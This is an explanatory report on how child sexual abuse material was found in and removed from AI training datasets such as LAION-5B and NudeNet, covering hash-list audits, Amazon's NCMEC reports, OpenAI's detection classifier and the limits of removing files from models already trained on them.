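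The Canadian Centre for Child Protection compared the images with its records, reviewed the results by eye, and found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be harmful, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. The total includes "other harmful and abusive material of minors" as well as sexual abuse and exploitation material, so some of the images may fall outside the legal definition of CSAM.

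| | LAION-5B | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 5.85 billion links with captions | more than 700,000 images |
| Searched for unlisted material | yes | no |
| Suspected or known items | 3,226 entries | nearly 680 images |
| Share of the dataset | about 1 in 1.8 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Narrower count | 1,008 validated by outside organisations | more than 120 showing identified or known victims |

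The share is well over a thousand times higher in NudeNet, but the audits differed too much for an exact comparison. Stanford checked a small part of a general collection after many links had died, while the Centre had the files of a dataset that consists largely of sexual images. The high share makes a match in NudeNet stronger evidence of abuse material. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a collection of this size would produce fewer than one false match on average, and the Centre found nearly 680 images. Similarly composed images might raise that rate, but the Centre could reject false matches by looking at them.

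The Centre searched only for material it already knew, so "suspected" presumably refers to images in its records whose status it had not been able to determine, perhaps because the person's age was unclear. The count would not include any abuse image in NudeNet that had never reached the Centre. The audit found listed material in the dataset six years after its release.

By then, more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it, according to the Centre. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. Researchers who used the dataset would have had copies of the images, while those who used only the classifier would have had just its weights. The Centre does not present the 50 works as a representative sample, but if they were, about 65 of the 250 would have used the images themselves. The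 AI Incident Database's *AI Training Dataset for Detecting Nudity Allegedly Found to Contain CSAM Images* notes the legal risk to researchers who had unknowingly held the material.

The Centre sent a removal notice to the site that distributed the dataset, and the identified images are no longer available there. It also recommended that research ethics boards ask where a project's training data came from, and that distributors give users a way to report illegal content.

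No outside audit of another dataset appears to have followed in 2026. The four latest releases on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Press & Media* page, dated May to November, are about other subjects.

### What an audit can establish when few people may look

Unlike in most research, examining the data to check a result could be a crime. Possessing real abuse material is "practically a strict liability offense" in the United States, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn explained in Moderated Content's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, meaning that prosecutors need to prove comparatively little beyond possession itself. Thiel said in the interview with Hendrix that researchers are not allowed to search for such material and would have to report any they came across. These restrictions help to explain why the suspicions about LAION-5B remained anecdotal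 for so long.

The exceptions vary by country and mostly cover particular institutions. Canadian law has exceptions for research, and Bryce Westlake, an American criminologist, told 404 Media that he relies on colleagues in Canada to verify or clean data. In Britain, the IWF may download, view and keep the material for its work under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Two researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have law enforcement status and do this work in a secure police facility.

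Kale and colleagues report that hotlines can give other institutions limited, secure access to abuse material for building detection tools. Police forces have the legal authority to analyse the material but may lack the money or technical skill. Researchers have no standard collection of abuse images for comparing detection methods, because most of them could not legally use one.

A match that a hotline has confirmed is solid evidence that a dataset contains abuse material. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the dataset is free of it, because the material may be missing from the hash list, altered too much to match, or behind a dead link.

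Other researchers also have difficulty repeating the work. Thiel could not publish the 3,226 entries, because the list would lead people to the material. Another team with access to the same tools could repeat the matching, but one of a few hotlines would again have to make the final judgement. In the LAION-5B audit, one organisation searched and another verified, whereas the Canadian Centre did both for NudeNet. Its experience is a good reason to trust the findings, but outside researchers cannot check them by looking at the images.

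### Why outsiders can audit only open datasets

An outside auditor needs the dataset, or at least a list of its contents. Birhane and colleagues made this point in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit of hateful language in two LAION datasets, and regretted that more and more organisations were withholding their datasets. Their audit was legally simpler than Thiel's because they could read the captions. But neither audit would have been possible if LAION had kept its data secret.

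LAION-5B got bad publicity partly because it was open. Thiel's team scanned no other dataset for the report, so similar images may exist in other public collections, as Fortune (2023) noted. Thiel suspected that other generative models had the same problem "to varying degrees", including those whose training data outsiders could not examine. That suspicion is reasonable, given how much abuse material is on the ordinary web, but it is not a finding about any particular company.

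The companies' replies may be accurate, but outsiders have to take them on trust. OpenAI said that it did not use LAION's data. Google said that it had used the older LAION-400M only for its first Imagen research model, which it never released. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B. It also said that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5, which was at the centre of the criticism. Stability AI did not tell The Register whether its filtered part had contained abuse material.

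When a dataset is secret, an auditor might try testing the model instead. Researchers can recover training images from a generator, but Kale and colleagues point out that current methods would require prompting it for abuse material, which is illegal in the United States. Even a successful test would recover only images the model had memorised.

Since 2023 the gap has probably widened. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, which makes it hard to tell how far current image generators still depend on LAION. Thiel had already noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion seemed to have better safeguards but came with less information about their training. Developers can avoid an embarrassing audit by keeping their datasets private. Thiel argued that closed datasets should also be open to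 public audit. Kale and colleagues recommend a more modest rule, that developers disclose whether they filtered their training data for abuse material. This disclosure would not show how well the filtering had worked.

Even an open dataset becomes harder to audit over time if it consists of links, because the images go offline. An audit of LAION-5B at its release, when far more of the images were still online, would have found more abuse material.

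A company that scans its own training data avoids this problem, because it has the files. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its data in 2025, far more than the two outside audits combined. But child safety officials said the company had not told them where the material came from. Without that information, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether other developers have collected the same images.

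## Removing listed files from a dataset already published

A company that scans its own private training data can delete what it finds. But LAION had already published LAION-5B, and many other people had copies by the time of the Stanford audit. LAION finished its clean-up on 30 August 2024, when it released Re-LAION-5B. Its accompanying dated record is the fullest public account of cleaning a dataset with hash lists, and the case is a good test of whether takedown can reach every copy.

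### From withdrawal to re-release

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. It took down every version and derived dataset it could reach, and asked anyone else with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION described the withdrawal as temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of such data.

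Over the following months, three organisations sent LAION hashes to compare with the dataset.

| Source of the hashes | Received in 2024 | Hashes | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | February and March | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | March | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | April | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total | | about 16.2 million | 2,861 |

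LAION removed 2,236 links rather than 2,861 because some links matched hashes from more than one source. At most 18 links can have matched all three, so between 607 and 625 links matched at least two. Stanford's short list produced the most matches because it came from an audit of this dataset, while the hotlines' lists cover the internet as a whole.

The number of links LAION removed depended heavily on which hotline's list it used. LAION was already working with the IWF when the audit came out. If it had used only the IWF's list, it would have removed 18 links, less than 1% of the eventual total. The Canadian Centre's list is about six times as long but produced more than 60 times as many matches. LAION doesn't explain the gap, but it may be because the Centre's Project Arachnid gathers copies from the open web, where LAION's images also came from.

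LAION compared these lists with hashes it had computed in March 2023 to detect tampering, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, had advised. This meant LAION didn't have to open the links and download the images again, including the illegal ones. Publishers without such hashes can't repeat this procedure. Only two of the datasets Carlini and colleagues studied came with cryptographic hashes when they began contacting the maintainers of link datasets.

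Nobody at LAION looked at the matched images. In the same clean-up, LAION also handled 399 links reported by Human Rights Watch. The linked pictures might reveal private information about children but were not illegal, so LAION could inspect them. It confirmed the problem for only some of the links but removed all those that matched. An exact match with a hotline's list is much stronger evidence than a report of this kind, but LAION's policy in both cases was to delete when in doubt.

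### Why a list of deletions is dangerous

Thiel told Hendrix that removing the images from the datasets is harder than he expected when he started the audit, because the repositories that host these datasets record every change. If a publisher deletes a few thousand links to abuse images, the change log becomes a list of those links. Hiding the log would not solve the problem, because the old version is still in circulation and anyone could compare it with the new one.

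LAION's solution was to delete far more than the matched links. It released two versions of Re-LAION-5B. The first also omits about 65 million entries that LAION's automatic content rating and text filters had flagged as suspicious. The second, stricter version omits about 176 million, including most of the sexual images. The matched links make up about one in 29,000 of the entries removed for the first version and one in 79,000 for the second.

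This method mixes the dangerous links with harmless ones but doesn't make them secret, so it works better the more harmless entries the publisher removes. A platform could hardly delete 29,000 innocent pictures to conceal the removal of one, but the publisher of a training dataset can accept such losses, since even the stricter version lost only about 3% of its entries to this filtering.

The large deletion also lets anyone who still has the old dataset clean it by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting everything missing from the new version. They need no hash list or hotline's permission, and they never learn which entries were illegal. LAION suggests that hotlines' hashes could circulate more widely in the same way, mixed with a vast number of irrelevant ones. That would help small dataset builders who have no access to the lists, but they would also delete some innocent images. The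 hotlines would have to agree that the mixture protects the material well enough.

Thiel doubted that removing individual links would be enough. He told Hendrix that the datasets needed substantial changes, such as removing all explicit material or all images of children. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B removes most of the sexual images but not pictures of children in general.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

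LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse material known to its partner hotlines. It argues that the 16.2 million hashes covered everything the two hotlines knew of on the public web. It adds that many of the matched links were probably dead, because hotlines work to get such material taken offline. Stanford had validated 1,008 links as live in December 2023, so LAION estimates that the other 1,228 were dead. It concludes that its count "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of links.

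This is roughly right for listed files. When announcing the release, LAION's co-founder Jenia Jitsev made only the narrower claim that the dataset was cleaned of links to suspected material known to its partners, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). But LAION's own account also presents the number as an upper limit on all suspected links in LAION-5B. The comparison does not support this, because it used cryptographic hashes and so could not find resized copies or unlisted images.

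An exact hash comparison misses many listed images because files on the web often change. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, as downloaded in 2018. When they downloaded the same links again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way, such as being resized or re-encoded. The rate for abuse images may be different. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B, so a listed image may well appear at several addresses, and not always as the same file.

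LAION's own figures are the best evidence against the broad claim. The two hotlines' lists account for at most 1,147 of the removed links (1,129 plus 18), so at least 1,089, or nearly half, matched only Stanford's hashes. Without Stanford's list, the same reasoning would have given an "upper bound" of 1,147. Adding Stanford's 3,114 hashes nearly doubled that number, and those hashes came from an audit that had examined only about 0.5% of the dataset.

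The links that only Stanford's hashes caught could include altered copies that PhotoDNA recognised, images on NCMEC's list, and new images that the classifier picked out. Some may be legal, because Stanford's suspected images included unconfirmed ones. The figure of 2,236 could therefore be higher than the number of illegal images among the matches, but lower than the number in the whole dataset.

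At least 1,400 of Stanford's 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, although Stanford had been looking for suspected images in LAION-5B. LAION doesn't say why. Some of the files may have changed between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and the audit that autumn. If so, hash matching would have left their links in place.

Links that were dead by December 2023 may have worked when people downloaded the dataset, which also weakens the argument about dead links.

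The figure of 2,236 is a count of exact matches, and Thiel's guess that the dataset held several thousand abuse images has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Thiel suggested to Hendrix that an organisation that already holds all the images could run a better test by computing perceptual hashes for them.

Re-LAION-5B is nevertheless probably cleaner than this criticism suggests. LAION's software had rated nearly all the matched images as likely to be sexual, and LAION aimed its larger deletion at such entries. The deletion probably also removed many altered and unlisted abuse images. It may have removed more of them than the hash lists did, but nobody can check this without looking at the pictures.

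The result is also current only to July 2024, when LAION checked the dataset against two hotlines' lists. Both hotlines have added to their lists since. LAION still has its hashes, so it could easily repeat the comparison, but every correction would again have to reach everyone who had downloaded the previous version.

### Who should have been told first

LAION complains that it learned of the audit from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It contrasts this with computer security, where researchers usually tell the maker of a faulty product first, so that the fault can be fixed before attackers hear about it. LAION says that with earlier notice it could have acted sooner and shortened the time in which the links could do harm.

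The comparison is somewhat persuasive. A private warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset quietly, before people learned from the news what was in it. LAION took its copies down as soon as it heard, so there is little reason to think it would have delayed acting on one.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, however, said that its researchers had sent the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, which could act on them, and that removal of the source images was already under way when the report came out. Stanford also didn't publish the links. The general problem was already known. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, months before Thiel's audit began.

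LAION has the better argument about procedure, since Stanford would have lost little by telling the publisher first. But a few weeks' notice would have made only a small difference. A software company can send its users a patch, which many will install automatically. LAION had no such way to reach people who already had the dataset, and it needed eight months to produce a clean version.

### Copies that the withdrawal did not reach

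*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes someone who found their leaked medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because LAION's curators "are not hosting any of these images". That was true, but it left the person to pursue the host. Even if the host had agreed, anyone who had already downloaded the records would still have had them.

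The same is true of abuse images. LAION can delete a link and a hotline can get the original taken down, but neither step removes copies already downloaded. LAION could only urge people with copies to switch to Re-LAION-5B or compare their files with it. Thiel's report includes advice for people who need to keep the old dataset, and in the interview with Hendrix he presumed that some research groups had begun to consider what to do with theirs. Nobody can verify how many took action.

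Withdrawing a dataset may not stop people from using it. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, recounts a study by Peng and colleagues of three large image collections that their makers had retracted: DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. All three were still widely available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the retractions. Birhane and her co-authors think that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems. LAION's withdrawal, however, led to a repaired version, which gives people a reason to abandon the old one.

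Some publishers now plan for withdrawal before they release a dataset. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of deepfake recordings, will go only to verified academic researchers who sign a data-use agreement, and its makers will record who receives it. If a participant withdraws, they will notify every recipient, who must then delete that person's data. The makers acknowledge that "distributed copies cannot be recalled", so deletion still depends on the recipients' cooperation. LAION has moved in this direction by requiring people to state their affiliation before they download Re-LAION-5B, but this doesn't help it find people who already have the old version.

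Derived datasets are even harder to repair, because their makers may have copied the images, changed the captions and mixed in other sources. For *MONET*, released in May 2026, Jasper Research started with the old English-language part of LAION-5B and kept only entries that also appeared in the stricter version of Re-LAION. This use of Re-LAION, which LAION had proposed, removed 1.29 million images without a hash list.

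But MONET's developers describe this check only for the images from LAION. MONET also contains 18.5 million images from COYO-700M, which comes from the same web archive, Common Crawl. An image that LAION deleted could have entered MONET through COYO, from the same web address or a different one. This is a gap in one safeguard, not evidence that MONET contains abuse material, and the developers did run three detectors for sexual content over the whole collection. MONET includes the image files themselves, so an image stays in the dataset after the original goes offline. A hotline that gets an image removed from a website would have to ask MONET's maintainers separately to remove their copy. The maintainers do offer to remove items that users flag.

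The evidence on whether people still use the old LAION-5B is indirect. Several recent projects have moved to the cleaned version, including MONET and the image generator MOSS-Image. But *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook from June 2026, still presents LAION-400M and LAION-5B as the most common open sources of captioned images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, from January 2026, describes LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B, as widely used to train and fine-tune image generators. The developers of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni listed LAION-2B among their sources in October 2026. The old name doesn't prove that a developer used uncleaned files, since people may still use it for the cleaned version. The old dataset remains a standard reference, but there is no count of the uncleaned copies still in use.

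The clean-up also did not change the models that people had already trained on the old dataset. Months before the clean version came out, Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that he commended LAION's improvements when it was released, but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery.

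## Scanning data before a model is trained

A hash list is most useful before training, when the developer has every file in one place and can delete any of them without asking anyone. If nobody has copied or trained on the data yet, there are no other copies or models to track down. The models that Thiel called "tainted" would have caused less concern if their developers had removed the abuse images at this stage.

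Even then, a scan finds only images already on a hash list, and deleting the developer's copy doesn't remove the original from the web. Both limits matter for Amazon, which has reported far more matches from training data than any other company.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

In 2025 NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, compared with 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. Amazon AI Services, which reports separately from Amazon's photo storage business, sent 1.1 million of them, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). That was about 5% of all the reports NCMEC received that year.

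A Bloomberg investigation in January 2026, also published by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, found that Amazon had automatically checked data it obtained from external sources to train its AI models. Software compared the files with hashes of known child sexual abuse material involving real victims. Amazon removed the matches before training and reported them to NCMEC. It had deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything, and it told Bloomberg that this produced "a high percentage of false positives".

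Pfefferkorn calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon AI Services' reports rose from 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. The 2025 total implies nearly 4,000 a day in the second half.

NCMEC could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting service, the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they were "inactionable" because Amazon gave so little information about where an image had come from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC later told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not even include the file or its hash. Without an address, NCMEC cannot ask a website to take an image down, and the police have no lead. The scan may have kept the images out of Amazon's models, but it did not help anyone remove the copies on the web. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board,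 so NCMEC had little to gain from criticising the company in public.

The missing details also make it impossible to tell how much abuse material Amazon had collected. A "high percentage" of false positives could mean 30% or 95%, and copies of one picture may account for many reports, so the number of different abuse images could be far below 1.1 million.

Amazon defended itself in a statement printed in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The company said that when it set up this reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would not be actionable, because the data came from third parties. It said it had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not make its other reports less useful.

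That is a fair answer to the complaint about missing details, but not to the one about false matches. A report without an address may still concern a real victim, but a false match is not evidence of abuse. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false matches only in January 2026.

Amazon did not explain why it had no record of where the data came from. Software needs a picture's address to copy it from the public web, so somebody must once have had the addresses of the pictures collected that way. Amazon's suppliers may have left them out, or Amazon may not have kept them. According to McNulty, the AI-related reports from other companies, though far fewer, contained enough detail to pass on to the police.

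Much of the trouble arose because Amazon apparently used the same loose threshold to decide which files to delete and which to report. A loose threshold is fine for deleting files but not for reporting them, because each false report takes up a hotline's time. Amazon could have deleted every match but reported only the close ones, or checked the loose ones with a second hash, as Apple had planned to do. American companies must report suspected abuse material, and a cautious company might treat every match as grounds for suspicion, but Amazon could still have told NCMEC how close each match was.

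### The mistaken story of a flood of AI-generated images

For six months, many people believed that Amazon's reports were about AI-generated images. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. According to the headline, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "Flooding the Internet". A press release for a US Senate bill on keeping abuse material out of AI models later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading fast.

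Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn points out that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in that half-year therefore involved no such material.

The confusion started with NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it when they find an AI-generated image, when a user asks a chatbot for one, when a user uploads a known image along with a request, and when they find a known image in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, these reports look the same. NCMEC's technical documentation defines the label more narrowly, for files whose content is believed to be AI-generated, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn and a colleague in early 2025 that companies used it to mean various things.

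In March 2026 NCMEC published its own breakdown of the reports for 2025.

| What the reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that others found in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
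| Users altering abuse material with AI tools, without prompts | more than 145,000 |
| Other AI-assisted exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but too little information to tell how | more than 133,000 |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, less than the total of more than 1.5 million. NCMEC does not explain the difference, though rounding may account for much of it.

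About 7,000 reports, or fewer than one in 200, clearly involved users generating or possessing AI-generated material. The true number is probably higher, because some of the attempts may have succeeded and 133,000 reports were too vague to classify. But even if every report outside the first two rows involved a generated or altered image, they would make up only about a quarter of the total.

The 12,000 reports in the second row show that companies other than Amazon also found abuse material in training data. Bloomberg had quoted NCMEC as saying that these companies made just "a handful of reports". The figure of 12,000 is much higher than that, though it is only about 1% of Amazon's.

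Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. NCMEC designs the form and had known for about a year that the checkbox was ambiguous. Amazon could have explained in a few sentences that it was scanning training data with a loose threshold and that, as far as it knew, none of the matches were AI-generated. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to modernise its reporting system, which would allow for clearer reports. It added that companies largely decide what to report, so a better form would not help if they left out the details.

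NCMEC is right about that, but it decides how to present its totals and could have listed Amazon's reports separately in July 2025, as it did in March 2026. Amazon could have fixed its part even more easily, by adding the same short explanation to every report in the form's free-text box.

However, Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-generated abuse material goes too far. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC still received about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, six times the total for 2024. Most of these do not clearly concern generated images, so a massive increase is possible but unproven.

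The misunderstanding was also unfair to Amazon because it made the company's image generators look unusually likely to produce abuse material, when the reports came from scans meant to keep such material out of them. A company that never scanned its training data would have had no matches to report and so would have avoided the bad publicity.

### Why new images are missing from the lists

Even a perfect scan against a hash list would leave new abuse images in the data. Software can hash a new file in a fraction of a second, but it can't match that hash until someone has found the image and a hotline has verified it and added it to a list. Developers therefore have to scan their data again after the list is updated.

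The delay does more damage in training than on a platform, because deleting the file later does not change a model already trained on it. In 2025 the IWF added nearly 870 newly identified images and videos each day to its list. At that rate, a developer using a six-month-old copy of the list would be missing almost 160,000 entries.

Image generators widen the gap because they start from random noise and normally produce a different picture each time. The new picture's hash is usually no closer to a listed hash than an unrelated picture's would be. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, people often train models on images of real victims, and analysts often see new images of well-known victims. Even if hashes of the original photographs have been listed for years, the new pictures would not match those hashes.

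The IWF assessed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded. It found more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. These counts come from one hotline and may be too low. Analysts used to recognise many generated images by their polished look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit ones that looked like ordinary photographs.

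AI-generated images are still a small part of the unlisted material. The 4,586 images are equivalent to about 1.4% of the 317,101 images and videos that the IWF newly identified and listed in 2025. Most of the new entries must therefore have been ordinary photographs and videos that no assessor had seen before, so lists would lag behind even if nobody used AI to make abuse images.

Once a hotline has verified a generated image, it can list the image like any other. The IWF adds realistic ones to its main hash list and puts cartoons and other non-photographic images on a separate list. NCMEC also offers a list of AI-generated abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. These lists can block shared copies of a generated image, but not new images from the same generator.

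### OpenAI's classifier for unlisted images

Developers need a classifier to find unlisted images. Thorn and Google already offered such classifiers, but outsiders had little information about how well these tools worked. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* described most child safety models as "black boxes" with little standard documentation.

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse and separately flags images that may be AI-generated. Approved organisations can use it for free. OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was trained and how well it performs. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from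 NCMEC's past cases.

A classifier's recall is the share of abuse images it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged images that really show abuse. Flagging more images usually raises recall but lowers precision.

OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images but find about as many abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers would therefore have about half as many flagged images to check. OpenAI also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first result, since finding as many abuse images with 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right.

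"Twice as likely" also leaves open how often the flags are right. Precision might have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Three companies that tested the classifier before its release reported more specific results, although they measured different things:

- Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video generators for developers, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
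- At the video-making service invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is not quite a measure of precision, because a company may have other reasons not to ban a user.
- SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a measure of recall and does not count false alarms.

The figure from fal is the most informative about precision and is impressive for images that no hotline had listed. Precision would probably be much lower on a general training corpus, because abuse images are so rare there. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test used images uploaded to ChatGPT and that results may differ on other services. OpenAI also cautions that a score alone cannot establish that an image shows abuse, so experts have to review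 it.

The model card also shows that the classifier performed much worse on images tagged as showing Black children. Its main signal caught about 61.3% of these abuse images in the test, but between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged with other racial groups, so it missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often. A developer who relied on it to clean a training corpus might leave in a larger share of the abuse images of Black children than of other children.

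Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this depends on how closely the test images resemble real ones, and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They suspect that other classifiers have similar biases, but nobody can check because other developers have not published comparable figures. They praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and expect it to investigate the cause. They also note that the model card describes problems OpenAI can't solve alone, such as the field's lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data.

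Dataset builders may also have trouble getting access. An organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST offers free software for both tasks, but it cannot give a dataset builder legal permission to look at the images.

### What a match and a score can each establish

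| | Match with a hash list | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | a person's review of the listed image | similarity to the images used to train the classifier |
| Unlisted images | finds none, apart from chance matches | finds some |
| Age of the person shown | an assessor has considered it | the software can only estimate it from the picture |
| Link to a known victim | possible, if the hotline has identified the child | none |
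| Typical reason for a miss | the image is unlisted or too heavily altered | the image differs too much from the training examples |

A hash match relies on a hotline's earlier judgement of the image, while a classifier's score is an estimate about an image that perhaps nobody has assessed. The difference matters most when the person's age is unclear, because an assessor may be able to check police records, but the classifier's score is based on the image alone.

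A fairly low score may be enough to justify deleting a file. The developer would lose some harmless pictures, but fewer than under Thiel's suggestion to remove every image of a child.

Hash matching and classification work best in sequence. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known abuse material to its moderation models, so they need to check their files against hash lists first. The classifier can then scan the remaining files for abuse images that aren't on the lists.

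Neither method can show that a dataset is clean. If a corpus contained 1,000 unlisted abuse images and a classifier found 85% of them, 150 would remain. After people reviewed the images the classifier found, hotlines could add them to their lists, which would help other users of those lists. That only works if developers report the images with enough detail for a hotline to act, which Amazon did not do.

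### What companies promise, and what outsiders can check

Several large AI companies have promised to screen their training data. Amazon attributes its scanning partly to an industry pledge called the Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Abuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) commits the company to detecting and removing abuse material and other sexually exploitative material involving children from training data, and to reporting confirmed abuse material to the authorities. In that statement, OpenAI names the hash list and classifier it uses on images users upload, but does not say which tools it uses on training data or how much it has found.

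Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found possible abuse material when scanning their training data and had reported it to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic said they searched their training data too. Meta would not comment on whether it had found anything, and Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, said that many more companies had asked for help with cleaning datasets over the past year, including "some of the biggest players".

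Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves or from a supplier. The 12,000 other reports to NCMEC are better evidence that companies besides Amazon scan their data, because an outside organisation received and counted them. But NCMEC's breakdown does not name the companies, and the reports do not show how much data each company checked or how much it missed.

The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of how well it screens its data. A low count may result from clean data, a strict threshold or a careless search, and a high one from contaminated data or a loose threshold. Companies also differ in what they check before reporting. The video-generation company Runway reviews every flagged item by hand and sent NCMEC only 516 reports in 2025, according to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Amazon's 1.1 million reports were probably automatic.

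Outsiders would learn much more if each company published the number of files it scanned, the lists and thresholds it used, and the share of matches a hotline confirmed. None of this would require releasing the data. Some companies do not even explain where their data came from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI 0 on disclosing how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as public information on the internet and material from partners.

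OpenAI also hopes that removing abuse material from training data will prevent its models from learning to produce it. That goal is much more ambitious than keeping known files out of a dataset, and a scan cannot show whether OpenAI has achieved it.

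## Why a model can do what no removed file taught it

An image generator can make pictures unlike any in its training data, so a developer could delete every listed file and still end up with a model that can produce new abuse images. The last of the four premises, that removing the copy ends the harm, is therefore mostly false for image generators. OpenAI assumes this premise when it hopes that a model trained on clean data will not learn to produce abuse material.

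The assumption sounds reasonable partly because "the file is in the model" can mean three different things.

### A copy, a trace and a capability

The phrase may mean that the training corpus contained a copy of the file. The developer can find that copy by its hash and delete it before training.

It may also mean that the model has memorised the file. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes memorisation as the reproduction of "verbatim or near-verbatim copies of certain training examples". The weights then hold a trace of the picture that a hash list can't be used to find. (Whether the trace is legally a copy is a separate question.) A list could catch the picture only in the model's output, if the model reproduced it closely enough for a perceptual hash to match.

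Finally, the phrase may mean that the model can produce pictures of that kind. A model can have this capability without any such picture in its training data. Because the pictures the model produces are normally new, a hash list does not help.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes the data used in training from the "latent" patterns a model learns across many examples. A developer can delete a picture before training but can't delete a pattern the same way, because no single picture contains it. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can produce pictures that closely resemble the character.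 The paper mentions abuse material as a case in which removing the data may be necessary but is still not sufficient.

### How much image models memorise

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from its training pictures, and the best possible solution to that task always steers the noise back towards one of those pictures. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) explains that a model trained until it was perfect at this task would generate near-exact copies and nothing new.

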